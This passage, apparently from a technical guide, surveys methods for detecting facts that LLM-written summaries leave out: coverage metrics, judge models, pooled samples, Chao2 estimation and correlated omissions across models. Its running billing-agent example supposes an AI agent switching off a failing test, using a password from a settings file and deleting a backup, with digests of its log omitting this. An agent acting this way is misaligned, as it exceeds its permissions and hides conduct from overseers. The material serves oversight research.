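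The answering model also needs the option to answer that the digest doesn't contain the information. If the question is "Did the agent delete anything?" and the digest doesn't mention deletions, a model that has to choose yes or no may well choose no. Specific questions are better at revealing missing details. "How many tablets can the patient take at once?" would reveal a missing number that a question about the patient's medicines might not.

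### Checking entailment, and how three methods compare

An entailment check measures coverage without using questions. It splits the source and the digest into statements and counts a source statement as covered if any statement in the digest entails it. A general statement in the digest doesn't entail a more specific one in the source, so the check can reveal a lost detail.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared this method with question answering and with simply asking a model to list what a response covers and what it lacks. All three produce a set of covered statements and a set of missing ones, and the score is

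covered / (covered + missing).

The methods differ in how they get those two sets:

1. **Entailment.** A model splits the texts into statements, rewrites each to make sense alone, drops those with little relevance to the user's request, and then judges pairs of statements.
2. **Question answering.** A model writes questions about the texts, keeps the relevant ones, answers them from the response and from each background text, and compares the answers. Some of the models were poor at comparing quantities in different units, so the team gave those models a conversion tool where the software allowed it.
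3. **Direct listing.** A model reads everything at once and returns the two lists.

The entailment method takes a lot of computation because it also compares the source statements with one another to find duplicates. With 25 statements in the response and 100 in the source, it checks 14,900 relations. The question-answering method compares only answers to the same question.

The team tested each method with five open-weight models on two sets of contradictory texts. The first set included 1,200 responses based on pairs of Wikipedia passages that disagree, and people had recorded whether each response used neither passage, one or both. A good measure should score a response lower if it gives only one side. The second set used 500 facts, each with an invented alternative and longer synthetic texts supporting one or the other.

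Direct listing had the best average result. With the best model for each method, 85% of direct listing's results matched the labels, compared with 81% for question answering. Entailment did worst, probably because the model judged each pair of statements without the surrounding text. On the longer texts, however, question answering beat direct listing for three of the five models, and irrelevant material seemed to make direct listing less accurate. Question answering also varied much less between models, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for direct listing.

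These results are weak evidence for long sources, because noticing that an answer ignores one of two conflicting claims is much easier than noticing one missing event in a log with hundreds. To save computation, the team also shortened the background texts with a summariser before scoring. A search for omissions should skip this step, since the summariser could drop facts whose absence the measure could then never detect.

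The methods give different completeness scores for the same responses. Dejl and colleagues also had the five models answer 500 questions from an online forum, using three web texts per question. The most complete model scored 71% by question answering and 83% by direct listing, probably because the questions covered more of the small facts. A coverage score of 80% therefore means little unless the method is stated, and scores from two methods shouldn't go on the same chart.

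### Looking for gaps in meaning

Embedding checks use the least computation. Words with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, use this to look for source words that are far from anything in the summary. Their method, EmbedKDECheck, works as follows:

1. Convert every word in the source and the summary into an embedding and reduce it to a few dimensions.
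2. Put a small bell-shaped hill at the position of each summary word and average the hills. At any point x, the density is f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ), where K is the shape of the hill and the xᵢ are the positions of the n summary words.
3. Divide the lowest density at any summary word by the density at each source word. A result above 1 means that the source word is more isolated than any of the summary's own words.
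4. Take the highest result as the score for the whole summary, and list the words with scores near it as possible omissions.

Suppose a report says that a patient "underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection", and the summary says only that the patient "underwent surgery". "Hepatectomy" (the removal of part of the liver) and "infection" are in low-density areas, so they get high scores.

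The method runs on an ordinary processor with 2.4 GB of memory, which suits a hospital that can't send records to an outside company. But it compares words, not facts, so if the summary said that the patient did have an infection, the word would match and the score would improve. It also doesn't check whether a missing word matters, so an unusual but trivial word can determine the whole score.

The published test of EmbedKDECheck was easy. GPT-4 wrote 674 fictional French medical reports and two summaries of each, one from the full report and one after a program had deleted about half of the report's sentences. EmbedKDECheck separated the two kinds of summary with an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for flagging every summary. Oukelmoun and colleagues deleted half the sentences because smaller deletions often left no important omission. The result is therefore little evidence of how well EmbedKDECheck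 detects smaller omissions, such as a single missing allergy.

They also used a version of SelfCheckGPT to compare each summary with eight newly sampled ones, and got an F1 of 0.85. This version reduced each summary to one embedding and averaged its similarity to the other eight, so a single missing fact would hardly have changed the average. The result therefore doesn't show that EmbedKDECheck is better than comparing samples fact by fact.

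### Which measure to use

| What may be missing | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any fact on an agreed list | Fact-unit recall, as in FineSurE, with strict matching | No penalty for a fact that the list lacks |
| Facts that most people would mention, when there is no list | Pyramid weights from at least five human summaries, divided by all observed weight | Rare but serious facts count for little |
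| A number, condition or other detail | Specific questions written from the source | Someone has to think of the question |
| The reasons behind a conclusion | ARC | Needs a labelled set of required arguments |
| Enough examples from a list, or the order of events | GAMUT's checks | One fact can dominate a nearly empty tier |
| A fact that no sample mentions | Facts or questions taken directly from the source | The model that extracts them can overlook the same fact |
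| A large part of the source, when computing power is scarce | EmbedKDECheck | Untested on single missing facts |
| Content in general, across many digests with human references | ROUGE recall | Rewording a fact can cost as much as omitting it |

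## Asking a model what is missing

A simpler alternative to comparing several samples is to give a model the source and the digest and ask what the digest leaves out. In most set-ups that researchers have tested, model judges miss most omissions, though they easily catch added or altered content. The method takes only one call, and a judge that reads the source could in principle find a fact that every sample omits.

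### Deleted lines in poems, numbers and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the task. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A short program that compares the two texts line by line would get everything right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

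Three of the models also looked for inserted lines. On poems, all three had an F1 of about 99% for insertions, but between 30% and 74% for deletions. On code, they scored at least 86% for insertions and at most 36% for deletions. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and would look out of place in a poem or a program even to someone who had never seen the original.

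Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each token to the others in its input. A deleted line leaves no token for the model to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in every gap. Average F1 rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the markers also reveal how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

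The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would be less reliable at checking a nearly complete digest. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find what a digest left out. A digest rewords and condenses its source, so a judge can't find an omission by matching lines.

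### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues built their benchmark of clinical notes with deleted facts to test judges on this harder task. They released it in August 2026 with 500 pairs, each a complete note and a copy with one error.

The clinician-written notes in public collections had an average of seven to eleven important discrepancies each, so making a complete note took several steps. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three further model calls audited the list. A model then repaired the note to match the list. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 failed the strictest final check but stayed in the benchmark.

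The team created most of the omissions by having a model find every place where a note stated a given fact, then deleting the fact from all of those places or only from the main one. Two models from different developers checked that the right text was gone, no other fact had been removed with it, and the note still read naturally. They rejected 92 of 277 pairs. The main test set, which also includes pairs from an earlier version, has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 complete notes.

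The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, which varied in what the judge checked, how it answered and how many times they asked it. In the table, the "ranking" columns give the chance that the judge scores a flawed note below its complete version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns show how often the judge flags a note when given only that note and the transcript.

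| Judge's task | Answer | Times asked | Ranking: added or altered content | Ranking: omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
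| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Ranking scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Half of the designs included questions only about accuracy, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising, but the four that included questions about completeness still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

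None of the eight designs would be useful on single notes. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Changing the threshold doesn't help much, since AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 for every design.

Better wording of the prompt helped a little. The team's company uses a judge whose prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings. Telling a judge explicitly to look for omissions is therefore worthwhile, although this judge still missed about three quarters of them with that instruction.

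### Why averaging answers barely helps

Asking eight times instead of once improved the ranking of omissions by only 0.01 to 0.05. Averaging removes random variation from a judge's scores, but it can't separate two notes that get nearly the same score on average.

Averaging can also hide a correct finding. Suppose one run detects a missing allergy and scores the note 4 out of 10, while the other seven runs miss it and score the note 9. The plain average is 8.4, so a judge that flags only notes below 8 would not flag this one. Fox and colleagues used a winsorised mean, which replaces the most extreme scores with the nearest remaining ones. That would change the 4 to a 9, and the only run that detected the omission would have no effect on the average.

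When each run instead lists possible omissions, the allergy goes on the combined list even if seven of the eight runs miss it, and a reader can look it up in the source. If each run has a 20% chance of naming it, eight independent runs have an 83% chance of naming it at least once (1 − 0.8⁸). For the same reason, the pooled findings from three runs of Masimov and colleagues' fact-checker included about twice as many confirmed fabrications as the findings from one run.

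Pooling has the same limits here as with samples, so it works best with a judge that seldom raises false alarms. One judge in the clinical study had a long, hand-written prompt with eight worked examples and listed the critical omissions it found. Based on that list, it flagged only 9.6% of the notes with an omission, but also just 0.9% of the complete ones. Each run cost half a cent per note, so eight would cost about four cents. The benefit of the extra runs depends on whether they find different omissions, which the published rates don't show.

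### The same gap in answer keys

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. They showed models answer keys, based on the dictionary database WordNet, that listed the words for a given meaning. They had added two wrong words to some keys and deleted two correct words from others. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

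Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, caught 71% and 86% of the added words but only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. The 72B version caught 38% of the deleted words, but it also suggested about 5.5 unneeded additions per complete key, compared with about one for the smaller models. A few of those additions may be valid words that WordNet lacks, but a model that suggests so many words is bound to find some of the missing ones.

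The stronger GPT-5.1 behaved similarly on keys whose right answers were not in doubt. It received a list of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that should have included every word that fits the rule. It recovered 64% of the deleted words but also suggested additions to 54% of the complete keys. Chen and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that the model's ability to find omissions is hard to distinguish from its tendency to add words. The subtraction is rather harsh, since any addition to a complete key counts as a false alarm, while a detection requires the exact missing word.

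This gap matters when one model writes a digest and another reviews it over several rounds. If the reviewer mostly finds false statements, each round makes the digest more accurate but adds little of what is missing, so the digest can pass many reviews and still lack something important.

### Listing the facts first

The question "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives the judge something specific to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. A judge can therefore do better by first listing the facts in the source and then looking for each one in the digest. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

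The first is a pipeline of separate calls:

1. **Extract.** A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. **Audit.** Another model drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest with the severity rubric.
3. **Check.** A third model marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. **Look again.** A model searches the note once more for the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the passage that contains the fact.
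5. **Decide.** The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step makes a large difference. Averaging the verdicts into a coverage score gave 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. The scores were close because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. On a subset of 151 pairs, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate.

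The second way uses a single prompt. The team ran GEPA, a program that has a model repeatedly rewrite a prompt after reading about the prompt's failures. One of the resulting prompts had the judge mentally list the important facts and then check the note for them. It did badly at first, with 23.0% detection and 21.9% false alarms, because the judge could not reason before answering. When the team switched reasoning on, the judge gave nearly every complete note 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower.

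| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flags notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flags notes that lack a critical fact | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flags complete notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Ranking: added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per call |

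The single prompt finds more omissions, but its flag doesn't show what is missing, so the reader has to check the whole note again. The prompt also requests a list of omissions, but the evaluation used only the score. Its rates come from a majority vote over three calls, so that result costs closer to 14 cents. Single calls flagged 39% to 41% of the notes with an omission and 6% to 10% of the complete notes.

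Neither method has much room for adjustment. Lowering the single prompt's threshold by one point cuts its detection rate to 14.3%. If the pipeline also flags missing "supporting" facts, the middle grade, it catches 59.0% of the omissions but flags 35.7% of the complete notes, because good notes leave out many such facts. The pipeline needs a separate check for fabrications, since adding an invented statement to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts.

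Most of the pipeline's gain seems to come from giving a separate verdict on each fact. On the 151-pair subset, a plain judge that gave one overall score ranked omissions at 0.57. Adding the pipeline's list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.63. A simpler pipeline, which gave separate verdicts but had no audit, reached 0.79. A judge given a checklist should therefore answer every item instead of giving one score for the whole digest.

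The pipeline has an unfair advantage in this test, because the model that extracts its facts also wrote the fact lists behind the benchmark. But a cruder method that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts ranked omissions about as well (0.80 on the same pairs), so the approach seems to work without that advantage.

The benchmark results do not carry over to real notes without adjustment. Fox and colleagues ran both the pipeline and the single prompt on 261 notes from the commercial products in their census, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the rest, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the strict census had rejected. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%,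 compared with 29.9% at 9.8% for the best of the eight plain designs. This is a smaller improvement than the benchmark suggests. The pipeline's flags were often specific enough to act on, since 34 of its 45 correct flags appeared to name the fact that the census had found missing.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is gone but a second full statement remains. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. By comparison, it flagged 53% of the notes in which no trace of the fact remained.

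Fox and colleagues call this an open problem, but the methods' instructions partly explain it. The published checking prompt for the simpler pipeline counts a fact as captured even if it is in an unexpected section. The single prompt likewise tells the judge not to penalise a note for "recording a fact once". Someone who accepts a mention anywhere in a digest would want the judge to flag nothing here.

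The model's failure to report these deletions is a problem only if it matters where a fact appears. In 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. The team suggests checking coverage section by section, with questions like "Does the examination section record this finding?" They haven't tested this, and it requires someone to decide where each fact belongs.

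### When a direct question does better

Some evidence favours simply asking. Fox and colleagues repeated one of the plain designs, which asks for a single 0–10 score for accuracy and completeness, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Gemini flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of the complete ones, which isn't far below the pipeline's result with GPT-5.4. When Gemini also ran the pipeline's checks on the 151-pair subset, the pipeline detected 22.1% and the plain question 16.5% at the same false-alarm rate. Gemini was still much better at ranking added or altered content than omissions (0.96 against 0.68).

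Reasoning may explain part of the difference, because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely. When GPT-5.4 could reason at length, the plain question's ranking of omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and the GEPA prompt also reached 0.67 with reasoning. The instruction to list facts first may therefore add little when the judge can reason at length. The GEPA prompt's practical advantage was that complete notes nearly always scored 10, but the team didn't test whether the plain question does the same with reasoning on.

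Reasoning doesn't replace separate verdicts, though. Even with reasoning and the pipeline's fact list, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the simpler pipeline. It also cost about three times as much per note as that pipeline's checking step.

In Dejl and colleagues' comparison of coverage measures, a direct question also did better on average, although the task was easier. Asking a reasoning model directly is therefore a sensible first check, and any omission listed in its answer is worth looking up. An answer that lists no omissions is weak evidence that the digest is complete.

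### Using pooled facts as the checklist

The facts in several samples can also serve as the checklist. In the billing agent example, the five digests together contain nine real facts. A judge can answer one question about digest A for each fact, such as whether A says that the agent switched off a failing test, or whether A says that the agent used a password from a settings file. For each "yes", the judge should quote the sentence in A that says so. The supervisor then looks in the log for the facts that the judge did not find in A.

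A pooled list may be more manageable than one taken straight from the source, because it contains only facts that appeared in at least one digest. The cruder method in the clinical study listed about 62 facts per consultation and, without a tuned threshold, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. But the pooled list lacks the deleted backup, because none of the five digests mentions it. A list taken from the log could include it, so it makes sense to combine the two lists.

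The way a model is asked to list items from the source also affects the list's accuracy. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B which of 15 words fitted a simple rule. Its F1 was 0.40 when it listed the words freely, 0.53 when it filled in a form with an entry for every word, and 0.76 when it judged each word in a separate question. For a log, this suggests asking separately whether each entry belongs in the digest, instead of asking for a list of the important events.

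None of the studies above tested a pooled checklist on digests, but Chen and colleagues tested a similar method on answer keys. They drew ten keys from the same model at a high temperature, pooled the words, and had the model judge each one. Pooling raised the share of correct words found from 28–42% to 43–55%. It also brought in many wrong words, and the model was poor at rejecting its own suggestions. The final keys were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

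The filtering should work better for a digest, because a judge with the log can look for the entry that supports each fact, while the models had to judge the words from memory. It is more worrying that the pool of ten samples still lacked about half of the correct words. But samples of a digest should miss less, because condensing a text in front of the model is easier than recalling every word for a meaning.

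## Facts that every sample leaves out

In the billing-agent example, all five digests omit the deleted backup, so comparing them can't reveal it. A reader can use how often the rarest facts appear to estimate how much is still missing, or search for the missing facts in a way that depends less on what the model tends to include.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Research on wrong answers gives the clearest evidence that agreement can mislead. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer trivia and science questions once at temperature zero and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same as the first answer, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

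They counted both kinds in nine Qwen and Llama models, all now old, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

The team then tested four kinds of error detector on four models:

| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
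|---|---|---|
| The probability the model gave its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, which compares samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| A probe: a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary, so the errors look safer than the correct answers. The other three detectors' declines are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples.

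Tan and colleagues improved detection by giving a second model the first model's answer, training a probe on the second model's activations and combining the two probes' scores. AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08, or by 0.05 to 0.10 when the probes had been trained on a different set of questions. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters gave a small improvement.

This study tested wrong answers to short questions, so applying it to omissions from digests is an inference. The inference is reasonable, since a preference that produces the same wrong answer 16 times could also produce the same omission 16 times. But the study doesn't show whether systematic omissions persist as models grow.

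High agreement can be a poor guide to correctness even when it isn't complete. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in fewer sets (62%), and its majority answer was wrong in a smaller share of those (36%). Neither model is current, but the comparison shows that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more reliable.

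### Estimating what is missing from what is rare

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War. They needed to estimate how common rare code elements were, including those they had not yet seen. Their main idea, now called Good–Turing estimation, was to use the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and ten species appear only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 10/100.

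This version treats each observation as a single item, but a digest contains many facts, and some tend to appear together. Eriksson (2026) makes the same point about butterflies in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*. Species that like the same surroundings turn up together, so treating each day's catch as independent is more plausible than treating each butterfly as independent. For digests, the independent observation is the whole sample, and the data are a table showing which facts each sample contains.

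Ecologists use an estimator called Chao2 for such tables, which Chao and Colwell (2017) review in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*. Suppose m samples contain S distinct facts, of which Q₁ appear in exactly one sample and Q₂ in exactly two. The estimated total is

S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂).

If five samples contain 20 facts, with six in one sample and four in two, the estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 36/8, or 23.6. (If Q₂ is zero, the formula uses Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2 in place of Q₁²/(2Q₂).)

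The figure of 3.6 unseen facts comes from two simpler estimates. A sixth sample should add about Q₁/m new facts, or 1.2. The facts seen once have an average chance of about 2Q₂/((m − 1)Q₁), or one third, of appearing in any given sample. Unseen facts should be no more likely to appear than facts seen once. If each also had a one-third chance, there would have to be 3.6 of them to add 1.2 facts to the next sample. If they are rarer, there must be more of them, so 3.6 is a minimum.

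Five samples give only a rough estimate. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 40 facts, so between one and 20 could be missing. Their other formulas suggest that about four more samples would reveal 95% of the estimated 23.6 facts, and about 14 would reveal all of them.

In the ten-fact example, the digests contain nine real facts. Only the password appears in exactly one digest, and only the switched-off test appears in exactly two. The estimate is 9 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 9.4, slightly below the true total of ten. If the supervisor had counted the invented approval as a fact, S would be 10, Q₁ would be 2 and the estimate would rise to 11.6.

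### How small mistakes change the estimate

Because the formula squares Q₁, a few mistakes among the rare facts can change the result a lot. The table starts from the example with 20 facts and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | S | Q₁ | Q₂ | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6 | 4 | 23.6 |
| One invented fact gets into the table | 21 | 7 | 4 | 25.9 |
| A model lists one fact twice because two samples word it differently | 21 | 8 | 3 | 29.5 |
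| One sample mentions an extra incident, which a model splits into four facts | 24 | 10 | 4 | 34.0 |

The last row contains no factual errors, but its four facts came from a single decision to mention the incident. Counting the incident as one fact would give an estimate of 25.9. An estimate therefore means little without the rule used to split facts, and estimates made with different rules aren't comparable.

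Biologists have a similar problem, because DNA sequencing errors can add species that don't exist to their data. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) note in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* that researchers often remove everything seen only once for this reason. Doing that here would make Q₁ zero, so the formula would always estimate that nothing is missing. It is better to check that each rare fact is in the source and isn't a reworded duplicate.

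### Why the result is a lower bound

Chao2 estimates the minimum number of facts this model could mention, given this request and these settings. It can miss most of the very rare ones. Suppose the source in the 20-fact example contains ten more required facts, each with an inclusion probability of 1%. Five samples would reveal, on average, about 0.5 of these ten facts. The estimated number of unseen facts would rise from 3.6 to about 4.2, although nine or ten of the added facts would usually remain unseen. Facts with an inclusion probability of zero don't affect the estimate.

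Eriksson distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?", two questions that researchers sometimes confuse. Both are about what further sampling can find. Someone checking for omissions needs to know what the source contains, and can't learn that from the samples if the model never mentions some of it.

An estimate that errs low is useful when the risk is wasted effort. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies these methods to a catalogue of liturgical chants, prefers Chao's estimators partly because they are unlikely to overestimate the value of further cataloguing. For a digest, an underestimate is more dangerous because it can reassure the reader too soon. Once inventions and duplicates have been removed from the table, a high estimate is a good reason to draw more samples, but a low one shows only that repeating the same request would probably add little.

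### Uses with language models

Researchers have used these methods to estimate what language models could output but haven't yet. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced KnowSum, which repeatedly prompts a model to list things such as theorems or diseases. KnowSum removes invented items by checking databases, merges different names for the same item, and estimates how many new items would appear in 100 times as many answers.

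GPT-4o listed 702 theorems, and KnowSum estimated a total of 1,189. Qwen2.5-7B listed 444 but had almost the same estimated total, 1,162. Li and colleagues say that models typically reveal 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, although the percentages for theorems and diseases ranged from 19% to 100%.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have. Each answer has one meaning, so the simple Good–Turing formula applies. If ten answers have four meanings, two of which appear only once, the estimate is 4 × 10/(10 − 2), or five. A refined version of the formula was among the best methods for flagging wrong answers. But if all ten answers have the same meaning, the simple formula gives an estimate of one, whether the answers are right or wrong.

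Spangher, Ho and colleagues used a relative of Chao2 in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026) to estimate how many useful instructions their search for better prompts had not yet found. The search drew instructions from the web, from a model's suggestions and from prompts that a program had already improved. They warn that the estimate excludes any instructions these sources could never produce. The same limit applies to digests, and the only way around it is to change how the facts are found.

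### Another model family

A second model is the most obvious change, since it may include facts that the first model always omits. How much it helps depends on how often each model omits a fact and how strongly their omissions are correlated. If two models omit required facts at rates q₁ and q₂, and the correlation between their omissions is ρ, then

P(both omit a fact) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

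*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to cases where two models accept the same false claim. The formula holds for any two yes-or-no events, so it also works for omissions.

Suppose two models each omit 20% of the required facts. If their omissions were independent, 4% of the facts would be missing from both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% are missing from both, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model omits only 10%, the share missing from both falls to 6.3%. In this example, a more complete second model helps more than a less similar one.

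The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who used probes to read 15 models' judgements from their activations. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models accepted a false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of probe, this happened slightly more often in mixed pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

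Larger groups of models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

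These studies measured mistakes, and models can make different mistakes on the same question. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error, but Llama may have given a different wrong answer on some of the others. Omissions can't differ in this way, because a fact is either included or left out, so two models probably omit the same fact more often than the 9.6% suggests.

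*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* provides the closest evidence on how models choose content. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, then compared each model's top fifth with passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each picked 14 and had 8.7 in common, compared with 4.1 for two readers.

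Some of this overlap comes from choosing sentences of similar length in similar parts of the document. After allowing for that, the two models shared 2.8 extra sentences, compared with 0.6 for two readers. This pair agreed more than most. The median excess among all pairs of models was 2.3 times the readers' figure. The median was about three times as high for pairs of models from 2026 as for pairs from 2024. If that trend continues, the newest models may be less useful for finding one another's omissions.

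The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people. The models ranked every sentence and the team kept the top-ranked ones, but for each reader the team took a random selection from everything they had highlighted. When the team treated the models the same way, the gap halved. Highlighting a sentence for oneself is also a different task from deciding what a digest must contain.

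A second model is still worth trying. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 disagreed on about five of their 14 choices, and each disagreement is a possible omission to check. It may matter little which company makes the second model, because *Behavioral Analysis* found that models from the same family didn't consistently agree more than others about which claims to include. A better way to choose would be to test a few models on sources whose required facts are known and pick the one that includes the most facts the first model omits.

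Facts from the second model should go into the pool without being put to a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote would discard many correct answers that only a minority of models gave, but someone with the source can check minority facts against it.

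### Another prompt or role

Rewording a request changes some outputs much more than others. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example with the options in a different order. On a medical benchmark, the answers to more than half of the questions changed between formats, although overall accuracy barely changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, only about a fifth of the answers changed, and many errors persisted in every format.

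Rewording the instructions may do even less to change which content a model selects. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe paraphrased their instructions, the agreement between GPT-5.4's new and original choices was 91% as high as the agreement between two runs with identical instructions. Rewording "summarize this log" is therefore unlikely to reveal many systematic omissions.

Changing the task should work better. A supervisor could ask the model to list everything the agent deleted or changed, or to write as a security auditor looking for reasons to reject the work. Either request makes the deleted backup more relevant, which could raise the probability that the model mentions it from near zero to near one. This is a reasonable guess, since neither of the two studies measured the effect of a new role.

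Varying the output format may also help a little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programs into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way less often if they used different formal languages. The rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. For a digest, the equivalent might be asking for a timeline or a table instead of prose.

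### Separate passes over parts of the source

A digest has room for only part of a long log, so a fact in the middle can be left out in favour of anything else in the log. If the model summarizes the log in ten parts, only material from the same part can take that fact's place. Splitting the list of papers helped both models in the literature-screening test.

Splitting a document may also help recover facts that several models leave out. The sentences chosen by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 overlapped by 62%, compared with the 42% expected from sentence position and length alone. If models favour the same parts of a document, adding another model won't help much with the rest, but a separate pass over each part should. Nobody has measured how many systematic omissions this recovers from logs or transcripts.

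The supervisor should use these passes only to find candidates, because each part will produce some facts that matter locally but don't belong in a digest of the whole log. The parts should overlap slightly, so that an action and its reversal a few lines later are less likely to end up in separate passes.

### Direct questions

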